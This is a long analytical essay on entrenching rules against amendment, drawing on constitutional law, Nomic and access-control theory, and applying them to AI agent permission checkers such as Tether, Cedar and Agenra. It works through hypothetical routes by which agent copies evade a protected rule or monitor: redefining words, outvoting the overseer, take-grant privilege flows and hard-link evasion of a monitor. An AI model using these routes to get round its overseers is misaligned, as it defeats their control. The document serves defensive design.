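Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other about the change in line 2, which the officer has signed and the agent has not. Consistent premises can't imply a conclusion that contradicts one of them, so the deduction fails. If new rules become valid only through deductions of this kind, the new change rule is not valid.

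H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, had answered an earlier version of the argument in 1964, writing that the old and new clauses "relate to different periods of time" and therefore don't conflict. Ross replied that repealing the old clause ends the conflict between two laws in force, but the deduction uses the clauses as sentences, and the sentences still contradict each other. Ross also held that withdrawing a premise removes the support for its conclusion, so a new clause can't rest on one that no longer applies. Suber thinks Ross is right about the logic, but allows that a logic with times written into its rules would probably remove the contradiction.

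It would, but only if one rule stays fixed. The first premise becomes "a change is valid if and only if it follows the procedure in force when it is made", and no amendment in the example alters that sentence. Ross's own solution is similar. Ross supposed that every constitution rests on an unwritten norm, which requires people to obey the authority named in the amendment clause until it names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. Afonso da Silva (2004), in *A Fossilised Constitution?*, objects that Ross gives no reason to prefer this norm to others, such as one that lets citizens resist any successor. Norbert Hoerster objected that after a hundred generations of amendments nobody would care about the original norm, only about whether people accept the current clause.

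These are good objections in law, but in a computer system Ross's norm can be the code loop that reads the current rules, tests a proposed change against them and saves the result. The loop's wording is not in doubt, and the loop is not one of the rules it applies. The company can therefore escape Ross's puzzle, but it has to know who can edit the loop.

Suber instead concludes that the contradiction is real and that law can function despite it, because "law is what is accepted as law". By 1990, 47 American states had amended their own amendment clauses, and Suber found no court that had struck down such an amendment and no losing party that had called one contradictory. A checker that uses ordinary logic can't allow a contradiction, because it could then prove any statement, including Approved(mirror). A designer who writes the change rules as axioms therefore has to include the times.

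### Nomic

Suber invented Nomic, a game in which a move is a proposal to change the rules. Its initial rules come in two tiers, with rules 101 to 116 "immutable" and rules 201 to 213 mutable. Players can still change an immutable rule by first *transmuting* it into a mutable one, which takes a unanimous vote, and then amending or repealing it like any other. Ordinary changes also need unanimity at the start, but after two rounds of turns a majority is enough unless the players have decided otherwise. Suber designed the tiers to imitate the American constitution, which protects basic rules from hasty change without making them permanent.

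Ross's puzzle never stops play, because rule 115 permits changes to the rules about changes, including changes that repeal the rules that authorize them. Rule 116 permits whatever the rules don't regulate, the opposite of default deny, except that players may change the rules only if some rule allows it. Suber points out that players could therefore, in principle, end their power to change the rules by removing every rule that grants it. Rules 104 and 114 guard against this, but players can transmute and repeal those too.

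The two tiers protect the wording of the rules, but players can still disagree about what the words mean. Players of Agora, a Nomic played online since 1993, have argued at length about the phrase "rule change", which appears 20 times in Suber's initial rules, according to the Agora Wiki. The definition in rule 103 leaves open whether only an adopted proposal can change a rule, or whether one rule can also change another directly.

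### Redefining a word in a protected rule

Suppose the company manages its constraint language as a small Nomic with these four rules:

- Rule 1 (protected): a secret file may go only to an approved host.
- Rule 2 (protected): changing a protected rule takes a unanimous vote.
- Rule 3 (ordinary): a host is approved if the security team has listed it.
- Rule 4 (ordinary): the voters are the security officer and two copies of the file agent.

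A majority can change an ordinary rule. The first copy of the agent proposes to repeal Rule 1, the officer votes no, and the proposal fails. The second copy then proposes a new Rule 3, under which a host is approved if it has a valid encryption certificate. It passes two to one. The host mirror has a certificate, so payroll may now go there, even though Rule 1 has not changed.

In Nomic, an immutable rule overrides a mutable one when they conflict. That wouldn't help the officer, because Rule 1 doesn't define "approved" and so doesn't conflict with any definition of it. The two copies could also have amended Rule 4 to remove the officer from the list of voters and then repealed Rule 1 unanimously.

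The repair is to protect every definition that a protected rule depends on, directly or through other definitions, as comparator does for the statement of a Lean theorem. Here that would put Rules 3 and 4 under protection. It would also take in the security team's list of hosts, which the company can't freeze because it keeps buying servers. What it can protect is the rule about who may edit the list. (None of this deals with Publish, which gets around Rule 1 without changing any word in it.)

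### Repealing the protection first

Rule 2 protects itself, because it is a protected rule and applies to all protected rules. If it were an ordinary rule, a majority could repeal it and then repeal Rule 1. Constitutional lawyers call this two-step repeal *double amendment*.

Some constitutional protections against change have failed. The 1855 constitution of New South Wales, then a British colony, required special majorities for changes to the legislature's upper house. But it did not protect that requirement itself, and the legislature repealed it in 1857. Portugal's constitution listed principles that every amendment had to respect, but the amendments of 1989 changed or removed some of the protected provisions with little dispute.

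In Brazil the argument is still theoretical. Article 60 of the constitution forbids amendments that aim to abolish the federal system, free elections, the separation of powers or individual rights, but the list doesn't include Article 60 itself. Manoel Gonçalves Ferreira Filho, a Brazilian constitutional lawyer, infers that Congress could delete an item from the list and then abolish what the item had protected. Afonso da Silva disagrees, arguing that the body that made the constitution gave Congress both its amending power and the limits on it, and that an authority can't loosen limits set by a higher one. He accepts that Congress might pass such an amendment anyway and that the courts might apply it. In that case the country would have a new constitution that wasn't legally derived from the old one.

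A few German states, including Hesse, list the amendment rules among their unchangeable provisions. Afonso da Silva thinks this merely repeats what logic already requires. That may be right for a court, but a checker enforces only the limits that someone has written down, so the company has to include a line protecting the amendment rules.

New South Wales provided the classic test of a clause that protects itself. In 1929 its parliament added section 7A to the state constitution. Under this section, a bill to abolish the upper house, the Legislative Council, could not go to the Governor for royal assent until voters had approved it in a referendum. Subsection 6 applied the same condition to any bill to repeal section 7A. The following year, both houses passed two bills, one to repeal section 7A and the other to abolish the Council, and a new government planned to submit them for assent without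 a referendum.

Members of the Council sued and won in the state's Supreme Court, then by three judges to two in the High Court of Australia. The Privy Council in London heard the final appeal and upheld the decision in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932). The government had argued that a legislature can't bind its successors. Hart later drew a distinction that fits this dispute. A legislature has *continuing* power if it can always make any law, which means that it can't limit its own future power, and *self-embracing* power if it can impose such limits.

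The Privy Council relied on a British statute, the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, so it didn't need to settle which kind of power legislatures have in general. The Act allowed colonial legislatures to change their own constitutions, powers and procedures, but only in the "manner and form" that the laws in force required. Section 7A was one of those laws. Its subsection 6 closed the two-step route, and the 1865 Act, which New South Wales could not repeal, gave the courts a reason to enforce it. Loveland's *Abolition of the Legislative Councils in Queensland and New South Wales* describes this protection as covering entrenchment only "for certain purposes", and the Act did not mention ordinary subjects such as taxes.

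New South Wales later adopted a procedure for passing bills without the Legislative Council's consent, and in *Clayton v Heffron* (1960) the High Court allowed the government to use it for a bill to abolish the Council. That procedure also required a referendum. Voters rejected the bill in 1961, and the Council still exists.

The file agent's company can copy both parts of this arrangement. Rule 2 should explicitly cover itself, and the loop that applies it should be code that no voter can edit.

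### A procedure that enlarges itself

A procedure for changing rules can also be used to loosen its own requirements. Britain's Parliament Act 1911 allowed the House of Commons to pass most bills without the consent of the House of Lords, provided it passed the bill in three successive sessions over at least two years. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to pass a second Parliament Act, which reduced the requirement to two sessions and one year. In 2004 it used the faster procedure to ban hunting with dogs.

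In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), supporters of hunting argued that the 1949 Act was invalid and that the hunting ban was therefore invalid too. They relied on a principle close to Afonso da Silva's, that a body given a limited power can't use that power to enlarge it. Nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected the claim. The 1911 Act applied to "any public bill" with a few stated exceptions, and a bill to amend the 1911 Act was not one of them.

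One of the exceptions is a bill to keep a parliament in office for more than five years, which still needs the Lords' consent. The text doesn't explicitly protect the exception itself, so the Commons could try to delete it with one bill and postpone the election with another, though no government has tried. Several of the judges said they would not allow this, because the exception implies a ban on removing it in that way, but Lord Bingham, the senior judge, thought the wording permitted it.

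A checker that implemented the 1911 Act literally would accept both bills. If the company lets its agent make "any change" under some procedure, apart from a list of exceptions, the agent can also shorten the procedure and delete the exceptions. Each exception should therefore also cover changes that would remove it.

### Unamendable clauses and India's basic structure

Some constitutions forbid amendments to certain principles. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the basic principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Article 79(3) isn't on its own list, but few German scholars believe that parliament could remove it with one amendment and then change the protected principles with another.

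It has been less secure against interpretation. In 1968 parliament amended the Basic Law to allow secret surveillance of mail and phone calls, and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority held that Article 79(3) prevents parliament from abandoning the protected principles but lets it modify them for good reasons. This left the text unchanged, but it protected less than most readers had supposed. Afonso da Silva reports that German lawyers rejected the decision almost unanimously.

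India's constitution has no such list, and Article 368 gives parliament the power to amend it. In *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to six that parliament still could not destroy the constitution's *basic structure*. Parliament responded in 1976 with an amendment stating that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. The court struck this down in *Minerva Mills v Union of India* (1980). The judges reasoned that the limits on the amending power are themselves part of the basic structure, so parliament can't use that power to remove them.

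The same argument failed in *Jackson* because that court took a different view of what the higher authority had granted. The Indian doctrine protects itself from amendment even though nobody wrote it down, and judges can use it against attacks that the drafters never imagined. But people can't know what belongs to the basic structure until the judges tell them, and the judges have added features over the years. Under the German article, people at least have a text to consult. In both countries, whoever has the final say on what the protected principles mean sets the real limit on amendment, so the company should decide who has that role before it decides which rules to protect.

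The company can copy the German approach if it also protects the definitions of the words on the list. The Indian approach is hard to copy because a checker has no information about what the rules are for.

### Language models that write rules

Researchers have begun having language models write rules together, but few of these experiments test protected rules. Nomic inspired *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), in which agents read a description of a legal dilemma about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one proposal. A winning proposal earned ten points, and a tie earned five.

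In the main experiment, ten different open models played 120 rounds together over 24 runs. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds, Llama 2 won 16, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each, while 30 rounds had no winner. In a second experiment, five copies of one model played together and voted for their own proposals much more often. Llama 2 did so in 87% of rounds. Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models reduces self-support, but group size probably explains part of the difference, since an agent voting at random would pick itself 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% of the time in a group of ten.

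A more basic limitation for this question is that the experiment's agents can't change the rules for making rules. They can't amend earlier laws, and no law affects how they vote or score in the next round. Hota and Jokinen list the lack of amendment cycles among the study's limitations.

Peter Romero had models of several sizes from two families play a version of Nomic. According to PulseAugur's *LLM societies show mid-scale optimum for collective adaptation*, a short summary of the paper, medium-sized models were best at adopting rules and proposed the most varied amendments. Small models mostly made no rules, and large ones tended to vote restrictively or reach deadlock, especially in groups of mixed sizes. Deadlock would keep protected rules in place, though it is bad for a society that has to adapt. These results cover how much the players changed the rules, and don't show whether a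 majority would learn to get around a protected rule by redefining its words.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies five agents that share a fishery, which will collapse if they catch too much. They write laws as short Python programs that can fine an agent for an excessive catch, move resources between agents or expel a member. A sandbox tests each program, the agents vote, and the laws that pass stay in force in later rounds. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the survival rate of the whole community by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to feed all five, the advantage disappeared. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but voted them down.

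This experiment is the closest to the file agent's situation, since a program enforces the laws exactly as the agents wrote them. The researchers also limited what a law could do by giving the agents a fixed set of commands for writing laws, which the agents could not add to.

Other simulations let agents change their rules more freely, with less protection for the rules. In *Emergence World* (2026), agents live in a simulated town under a constitution that they can amend if at least 70% of all agents vote in favour. Its first article also allows revision through "emergent necessity", without defining the phrase. Nothing in the article protects the 70% threshold, so one successful vote could lower it for all later ones. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents receive a prompt with their society's results and instructions to consider survival and productivity when deciding whether to add,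 modify or repeal rules. A rule that prevents rare disasters may seem to have only drawbacks in such a review, because the results usually contain no disaster.

### Judges and checkers

Western Australia had a law under which any bill to "amend" its rules on electoral districts needed an absolute majority in each house of parliament, a majority of all members, not just of those voting. In 2001 the government lacked those votes in the upper house, so it introduced one bill to repeal the law and another to replace it, and argued that repealing a law is not amending it. In *Attorney-General (WA) v Marquet* (2003), the High Court of Australia rejected the argument and held that the bills needed the absolute majority. Johnston, in *Attorney General (WA) v Marquet*, notes that the decision reversed a 25-year trend in which courts had not treated such requirements in Western Australia as a significant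 restraint on parliament.

If a checker's rules mentioned only the action Amend, and the government had submitted the repeal bill as an action called Repeal, the checker would have let it through. This is the Publish problem again. Default deny would have stopped the bill, but it would also stop every harmless bill of a new kind. The judges, by contrast, could ask what the requirement was for and apply it to the repeal bill.

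Most of the legal protections in this section have depended on judges at some point. The implied ban on double amendment, the exception that several of the *Jackson* judges would have defended, and the whole Indian doctrine exist only because people read more into a text than its words. None of them carries over to a program that applies the words as written. But a checker can't be persuaded to adopt a narrow reading, as the German court arguably was in 1970, and it won't start treating a binding requirement as a formality, or the reverse, from one decade to the next.

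Suber met the same difference when he considered a computer referee for Nomic. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) recounts his remark that a program to track the rules and judge each move would need constant modification as the rules changed, so writing it would be as hard as playing the game. The remark is about rules in ordinary English. If players had to write their rules in a formal language with a fixed meaning, as the agents at the fishery do, the referee could stay the same. But the players could not make rules about things the language can't express, and once they may extend the language, somebody has to judge whether each new word means what its name suggests.

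The company could give that job to a language model, which can take a rule's purpose into account, as a judge does. The model would then be part of the trusted base, and the file agent could try to persuade it. A human referee can also be persuaded, but the company can at least reserve people for the rare requests that affect a protected rule or a word the rule depends on, and let the checker handle the rest.

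## Can anyone decide in advance whether new objects and rights will break a policy?

If the checker handles ordinary requests by itself, the company needs to know that no series of them adds up to something it would have refused. Creating a file, starting a helper program and sharing a folder may each be harmless, but together they might let a contractor read payroll. Operating systems researchers formalized this problem in the 1970s and proved that no program can decide whether every possible system has it, but a program can decide this for systems that restrict how new objects are created.

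### The access matrix

An *access matrix* is a table of who may do what to which object. It has a row for each *subject*, meaning a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too, because one program can hold rights over another. For example:

| | payroll | draft |
|---|---|---|
| officer | own, read | read |
| agent | | own, read |

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, added a small language of commands that change the table. A command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a fixed list of steps. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give anyone the right to read it. The commands and the names of the rights never change.

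The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands can add a given right to a cell that lacked it. The literal answer is nearly always yes, because owners may share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix first. For example, the officer could share payroll but won't, so the company deletes the officer's row and checks whether the right to read can still spread.

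### A matrix that imitates a computer

Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can answer the safety question for every system by showing that a matrix can imitate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At each step it reads the symbol under its head. That symbol and its current state determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one cell left or right, and which state it enters next. No program can tell for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

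In the imitation, each cell of the tape is a subject, and each symbol and each state is a right. The following matrix represents a tape that reads W, X, Y, Z, with the machine in state q and its head on the second cell:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

A subject represents each cell, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The right "own" links each cell to the next, and "end" marks the last cell the machine has visited.

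Suppose that when the machine is in state q and reads symbol X, it should write Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command takes two subjects. It checks that the first owns the second and that the second has the rights q and X over itself. It then replaces q and X with Y and gives the first subject the right p over itself. Each instruction of the machine gets a command like this. Instructions that move right also need a second command for when the head runs off the end of the visited tape. This command creates a new subject, makes the previous last subject its owner and moves the "end" mark to the new one.

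At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix can change only in ways that match the machine's steps. The right named after the final state appears exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that always answered the safety question correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Harrison and colleagues also describe a fixed set of commands that simulates a universal Turing machine. No program can decide, for every starting matrix, whether a system with these commands is safe. So even if the company froze every right and every command, it could still be unable to predict where rights will end up, because subjects keep arriving. Tripunitara and Li prove in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that safety remains undecidable even when the question is only whether one named subject can get one right over one named object.

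The theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it to the result that no program can decide, for every grammar, whether it is ambiguous. A program can still test for a stricter property that rules out ambiguity, and most programming languages have that property. Access control needs a similarly useful restriction that guarantees safety.

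### Restrictions that restore an answer

| Restriction | What it forbids | Cost of deciding safety |
|---|---|---|
| No creation | new subjects and objects | complete for polynomial space |
| Single-step commands | doing two things in one command, such as creating a file and recording its owner | NP-complete |
| Take-grant system | any other way of passing on rights | linear time |
| Typed matrix | circular creation, and deletions that nobody can reverse | NP-hard |
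| Typed matrix with small commands | the same, and commands with more than three parameters | polynomial time |

If commands can't create subjects or objects, the matrix has a fixed size, so a program can examine every matrix that the commands can reach, though there may be a great many. With 3 subjects, 10 objects and 4 rights, the matrix has 120 yes-or-no entries and about 10³⁶ possible states. The problem is "complete for polynomial space", which means it is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Harrison and colleagues expect it to need exponential time. They also point out that the limit on how many objects a real computer can hold doesn't make the question easy.

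Single-step commands can't perform the imitation above, which needs several changes at once. When a system has only single-step commands, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. The original proof assumed that deletions can't contribute to a leak. Tripunitara and Li found that this is a mistake, because deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the original definition. The result holds with a corrected proof, but the restriction to single-step commands is too severe to be useful. Sandhu (1992), in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, observes that a single-step command can create a file but can't connect it to its creator.

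Take-grant systems allow unlimited creation but only two ways to acquire a right from someone else. A subject with the *take* right over another can copy any right the other holds. A subject with the *grant* right over another can give the other any right it holds itself. Subjects can also create things, with whatever rights they like over them, and give up rights they hold. In *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, Lipton and Snyder (1977) found a method for deciding whether one subject can gain a given right over another, with a running time that grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

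These simple rules have a surprising consequence. Suppose an auditing program has the take right over the file agent, so that it can inspect whatever the agent can. The auditor can read payroll and the agent can't. Rights seem to flow only toward the auditor, but the two can reverse the flow:

1. The agent creates a helper called scratch, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The auditor takes the grant right over scratch from the agent.
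3. The auditor grants scratch the right to read payroll.
4. The agent takes that right from scratch.

The auditor has to cooperate, but if it is built on a language model, a planted instruction might be enough to make it do so. This symmetry also makes the question easy to answer. If every node is an active program, a right can travel along any chain of take and grant rights, whichever way each one points, so we only need to check whether a chain exists. Sandhu warns that the symmetry is not obvious from the rules and that small changes to them produce dramatically different behaviour.

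### The typed access matrix and the file agent

Sandhu's own model allows a much wider range of policies. Every subject and object gets a permanent type when it is created. The types form a graph, with an arrow from one type to another whenever a member of the first can take part in creating a member of the second. If the graph has no loops and no command deletes anything, a program can decide safety. Deletions are also allowed if a later command could reverse them, because the analysis can ignore them. This covers most ways of revoking access, but not the deletion of a right that expires after a fixed number of uses.

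The company could use this model to let the agent work with payroll without being able to pass it on. It is easy to refuse to let the agent share payroll, but harder to stop it from copying payroll into notes and sharing notes. Sandhu solves this problem for military documents, and the solution carries over with three types: User, Confined File and Reader. The officer owns payroll and gives the agent a "confined read" right, which lets the agent start a Reader that can read payroll but doesn't let the agent read payroll directly. No command lets a Reader write to or create anything.

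Users create Confined Files, and a User and a Confined File together create a Reader, so the arrows form no loop. To find out whether the agent could ever read payroll directly, a program does the following:

1. It puts the creating commands in order, so that a type exists before anything needs it as a parent. Here file creation comes first.
2. It applies each creating command once to every combination of parents. The officer and the agent each create one file, which makes three with payroll. Two users and three files give six Readers.
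3. It runs the remaining commands on these 11 subjects and objects until the matrix stops changing, and then looks at the agent's cell for payroll.

The cell contains "confined read" but not "read", so the answer is no. Adding more files and Readers later won't change the answer, because Sandhu proves that one representative of each line of descent can acquire every right that any later member of that line could. The problem is NP-hard in general, but these commands have at most three parameters, so the time needed grows only polynomially.

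All of this depends on the types, rights and commands staying fixed for the life of the system. If the agent asks for a command that lets a Reader start a new User, the arrows form a loop, and the procedure may never finish. If it asks for a command that publishes a confined file, there is still no loop, but the old answer no longer applies and the procedure has to run again. The company can let the agent create files and Readers freely, and repeat the analysis whenever the agent asks for a new type, right or command. Agents that start copies of themselves need a loop from a type to itself, which Sandhu can allow if the child is no more powerful than the parent.

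### When a wider permission breaks a task

People who run AI agents often change the agents' permissions. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) reports that the Progent system classifies changes to a tool's permitted arguments as narrowing or expansion. If the checker judges each call separately, only expansions can create a new danger, because a narrower policy permits no call that the old policy refused.

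The distinction stops being reliable when permissions can run out. In Agenra, a policy language with a checker written in Lean, each permission has a quota. For each call, the checker goes through the permissions in order and deducts from the quota of the first one that covers the call and has quota left. Suppose the file agent has permission to delete draft once, followed by permission to delete menu once. It can delete menu and then draft. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting menu uses up that permission. The second covers only menu, so the agent can no longer delete draft. But it can now delete menu twice if somebody restores it in between. Shivakumar and colleagues use an example like this to show that one widening can both block a legitimate task and permit a forbidden sequence.

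The same example shows that narrowing a permission isn't always safe either. If the company starts with the wide permission and narrows it, the agent becomes able to delete menu and then draft, which it couldn't do before.

A better rule for choosing which permission to use up wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each works once. The agent first asks for A. Whichever permission the checker uses up, the agent's next request may be one that only that permission covered.

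Shivakumar and colleagues instead prove that certain revisions preserve every workflow, meaning the new permissions allow every sequence of calls that the old ones allowed. These revisions can be any combination of adding permissions at the end of the list, raising quotas, and swapping neighbouring permissions that never cover the same call. For quotas, the proof shows that the new list always has at least as much left at each position as the old list. If the new list charges an earlier permission than the old one, the old list must already have used up its quota there, so the new list still has at least as much left after the charge. For other revisions, an untrusted program proposes a correspondence between the old and new quota counts, and Lean checks that it holds after every possible call.

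On 51 revisions written for the evaluation, the checks certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that did not. They also certified a real change in which the app builder Dyad doubled its free message quota, although Dyad refunds failed messages and Agenra does not. No one yet knows how often such checks would succeed on ordinary maintenance.

A revision can preserve every workflow and still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota for sending a report from one to two breaks no workflow, but it allows a second copy to be sent. Agenra searches for forbidden sequences separately, and only up to a chosen length. With six tools, a search up to six steps visited 66,575 states in under a second, while a search up to eight steps visited 12.3 million and took over two and a half minutes.

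The preservation proof covers new objects, including addresses that the agent discovers during a task and message texts that nobody listed. New actions invalidate it because it assumes that the tools stay the same. It also assumes that the tools return the same results under both policies, that calls happen one at a time, and that the agent can't edit the policy.

### What Cedar's checks can find

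Cedar is an open-source authorization language from Amazon Web Services. Its policies permit or forbid someone to take an action on a resource under stated conditions, and Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. A *schema* can declare the types and actions that policies may mention. Before deployment, tools can check policies against the schema, compare them with one another, and find policies that never have an effect.

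Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, have a language model write Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, while an ordinary program builds the schema from the agent's tool definitions. Cedar's tools then reject drafts that contain undeclared names, contradictions or policies with no effect, and a second language model judges whether the rest match the instructions. The researchers tried this on 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand, and the generated policies covered more.

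The policies also blocked all 89 runs that tried to write to a medical record during ordinary tasks with the agent's standard tools. Mondl and colleagues treat this as a good result because they measured how much of the rulebook the policies enforced, not whether the agent could do its job. Consistency checks evidently don't show whether a policy lets the agent do useful work.

A new tool requires a new schema, so the company would at least notice that its vocabulary had grown. Cedar would refuse Publish until some policy permitted it. But the policy set in this experiment included a rule named "default_allow", which would permit Publish immediately if it does what its name suggests.

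Cedar's analyses also consider one action at a time. They can't distinguish between uploading notes before and after the agent copies payroll into it.

### Proofs about every permitted sequence

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues built a monitor that can make this distinction, described in *Tether* (2026). Tether runs each of the agent's shell commands in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload. Files carry labels such as Public and Secret, and a copy inherits the label of the original. The agent can therefore upload a Public notes file, but not after copying a Secret payroll file into it. If the policy forbids any of the actions, Tether discards the disposable file system and the held network requests.

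Sistla and colleagues used a 24-rule policy in their tests and proved in Lean that seven properties hold after every permitted sequence of actions, however long. One is that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network. Each proof works by induction, showing that every one of the 11 actions preserves the property when the policy permits that action. The number of files doesn't matter, since a single case covers copying any file to any other. A language model searches for either a proof or a counterexample, and Lean checks the result. This doesn't conflict with Harrison and colleagues' theorem, because the search isn't guaranteed to succeed for every policy.

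Tether handles some extensions well. Sistla and colleagues prove that adding a rule never overturns a refusal that an existing rule would issue, and that no rule can bypass a policy marked as required. A new tool usually needs no new vocabulary, because the rules are written about effects. Whatever the agent calls its publishing tool, the transfer appears as an upload, so the existing rules apply to it.

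Sistla and colleagues suggest adding new abstract actions for database queries, but each new action would require another case in all seven proofs. The tested policy also ends in "default allow", so it would permit a new action until someone wrote a rule about it.

The translation into abstract actions is part of the trusted base, and it had gaps. In a small trial with ten tasks, an AI agent told to evade the monitor succeeded 40% of the time against an early version, which missed cases such as hard links (second names for the same file). After two rounds of repairs, the rate fell to zero. In replays of recorded runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model, but it also stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. Monitoring more than a fifth of the runs on each of two benchmarks, however, would have required understanding the content of the agent's work, which Sistla and colleagues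 think no formal monitor can do.

The proofs also take the initial labels as given. If someone relabels payroll as Public, all seven properties still hold, and the agent may upload the salaries. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that protects a different part of a policy, the evidence required before an action may run. Its test implementation covers only financial transfers. Under the standard, an operational policy may add to the evidence requirements of a root policy but may not remove, weaken, rename or reinterpret them. This rule doesn't cover file labels, so the company would need a separate rule about who may change them.

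## What do today's self-extending agent systems guarantee?

Adding an action to Tether requires extending its proofs. Three other 2026 designs treat extension as part of the system. In CBCL, agents teach one another new message types. In L3M, an agent writes its own tools. Proof-Carrying Contracts let people add tools and records as modules with proofs attached, while the agent adds only proofs about its own actions.

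### Teaching another agent a new message

CBCL takes its name from the "Common Business Communication Language" that John McCarthy proposed in 1982, which was meant to grow as programs improved. O'Connor published a draft specification of CBCL in November 2025. CBCL has eight core message types, including tell, ask and reply. Agents can add others by defining a *dialect*, a named collection of message types. Each new type has a template that turns it into core messages.

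One sample dialect, called logistics, defines a message type track-shipment. It takes a package number and, optionally, a route and a priority. The template turns it into a tell message to a tracking service, with the priority "normal" if the sender gave none. So an agent can write

(lang logistics (track-shipment "P7" :route "north"))

and the message expands to

(tell @tracking-svc (shipment-request :package "P7" :route "north" :priority "normal") :domain logistics)

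The definition of a dialect is itself a message, so an agent can send it to others, and they read it with the parser they already have. Before installing a dialect, O'Connor has the receiving agent check three rules:

1. *No recursion.* A template may not use its own message type, either directly or through other templates. Without this rule, someone could define a type called bomb whose template contains two bombs, and the message could double in size at every expansion.
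2. *Resource limits.* A dialect must declare how deeply its messages nest, how long their expansions get and how long they take to verify. The maximum is 64 levels, 8,192 characters and one second. The receiver enforces the declared limits again whenever it expands a message.
3. *Core preservation.* A dialect may not redefine any of the eight core types.

This leaves a weak template language that can fill in blanks, choose among a fixed number of cases and put the results in sequence. It can't add up the lines of an invoice or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. In Standish's terms, every dialect is a paraphrase, so a new message only abbreviates core messages the sender could have written out in full.

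### Why the messages stay easy to parse

O'Connor wants to ensure that no collection of dialects can make messages ambiguous. If two programs can interpret the same message differently, an attacker can write a message that passes a filter as harmless but means something else to the recipient. CBCL therefore stays within the *deterministic context-free languages*. Each of these languages has a grammar that gives every sentence only one structure, and a simple machine with one stack can recognise the language by reading from left to right without guessing.

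The proof is by induction on the number of installed dialects:

1. The core language is deterministic context-free. Its parser can always choose the next step by looking one symbol ahead.
2. Adding a dialect combines two languages, and a combination of deterministic context-free languages can fall outside the class. For example, "some a's, then equally many b's" and "some a's, then twice as many b's" both belong to it, but their combination doesn't, because a machine that has counted the a's can't tell whether to expect one b or two for each. CBCL avoids this problem by requiring every dialect message to start with the word lang and the dialect's name. The parser then knows which grammar to use before it reads the rest.
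3. So the language stays in the class after any finite number of dialects.

Step 2 works only if each agent's dialects have different names. An agent refuses to install a new dialect if it already has one with the same name but different contents.

The Lean development has about 5,400 lines in 16 modules and proves 176 theorems, 50 of them for this result. It contains no unfinished proofs and adds no axioms. The program meant for everyday use is written separately, in about 11,000 lines of Rust. O'Connor tests it against a parser extracted from the Lean code, which is weaker evidence than a proof about the Rust program itself.

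Agents can still mean different things by the same message. O'Connor writes that CBCL "guarantees syntactic safety but not semantic agreement". Two agents can install the logistics dialect, expand every message identically and still disagree about how fast a "normal" shipment should travel. A dialect can include sample messages with their expansions, and a receiver can run them through its own expander. This catches faulty templates, but not different understandings of a word. O'Connor treats installing a dialect as a public commitment to its declared meaning, which gives other agents grounds for complaint when an agent breaks it. CBCL does not govern what a tool does after it receives a message.

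### Tools with their permissions in their types

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that controls what agents can do instead of what they can say. Each agent gets a *grant*, a record of its permissions, from a human or from the agent that created it. When an agent starts, L3M makes a *token* for each permission in the grant. A network token, for instance, lists the hosts that the agent may contact. Any operation on files, the network or other programs needs the matching token, and only the module that defines a type of token can create tokens of that type.

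An agent that keeps repeating a procedure can write it as a Lean program, and L3M makes the program available as a new tool the next time the agent starts. Suppose the agent wants to collect all the notes about unfinished work in a large directory of code. A program can read the files in a loop and return only a summary to the language model, whereas without it the agent has to open the files one at a time, with a model call for each.

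L3M sorts operations into *effect classes*, such as reading files, writing files and using the network. A program has to list the classes it uses in its type, and Lean's type system ensures that it has no effects outside those classes. The type therefore also serves as a request for permissions, which a person can read without reading the code. If a program lists only file reading but tries to fetch a web page, Lean rejects it with a type error.

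L3M makes three checks when it loads a program:

- *The seal.* Lean can run code while it is still processing a file, so L3M first checks that the file is a single expression in a restricted form. It also rejects programs that use unsafe code, create tokens, or rely on axioms beyond Lean's standard three.
- *The type.* The file must have the type of a tool program, and it can use only the classes it lists.
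- *The surface.* The listed classes must be among those open to programs, and the agent must hold tokens that cover them.

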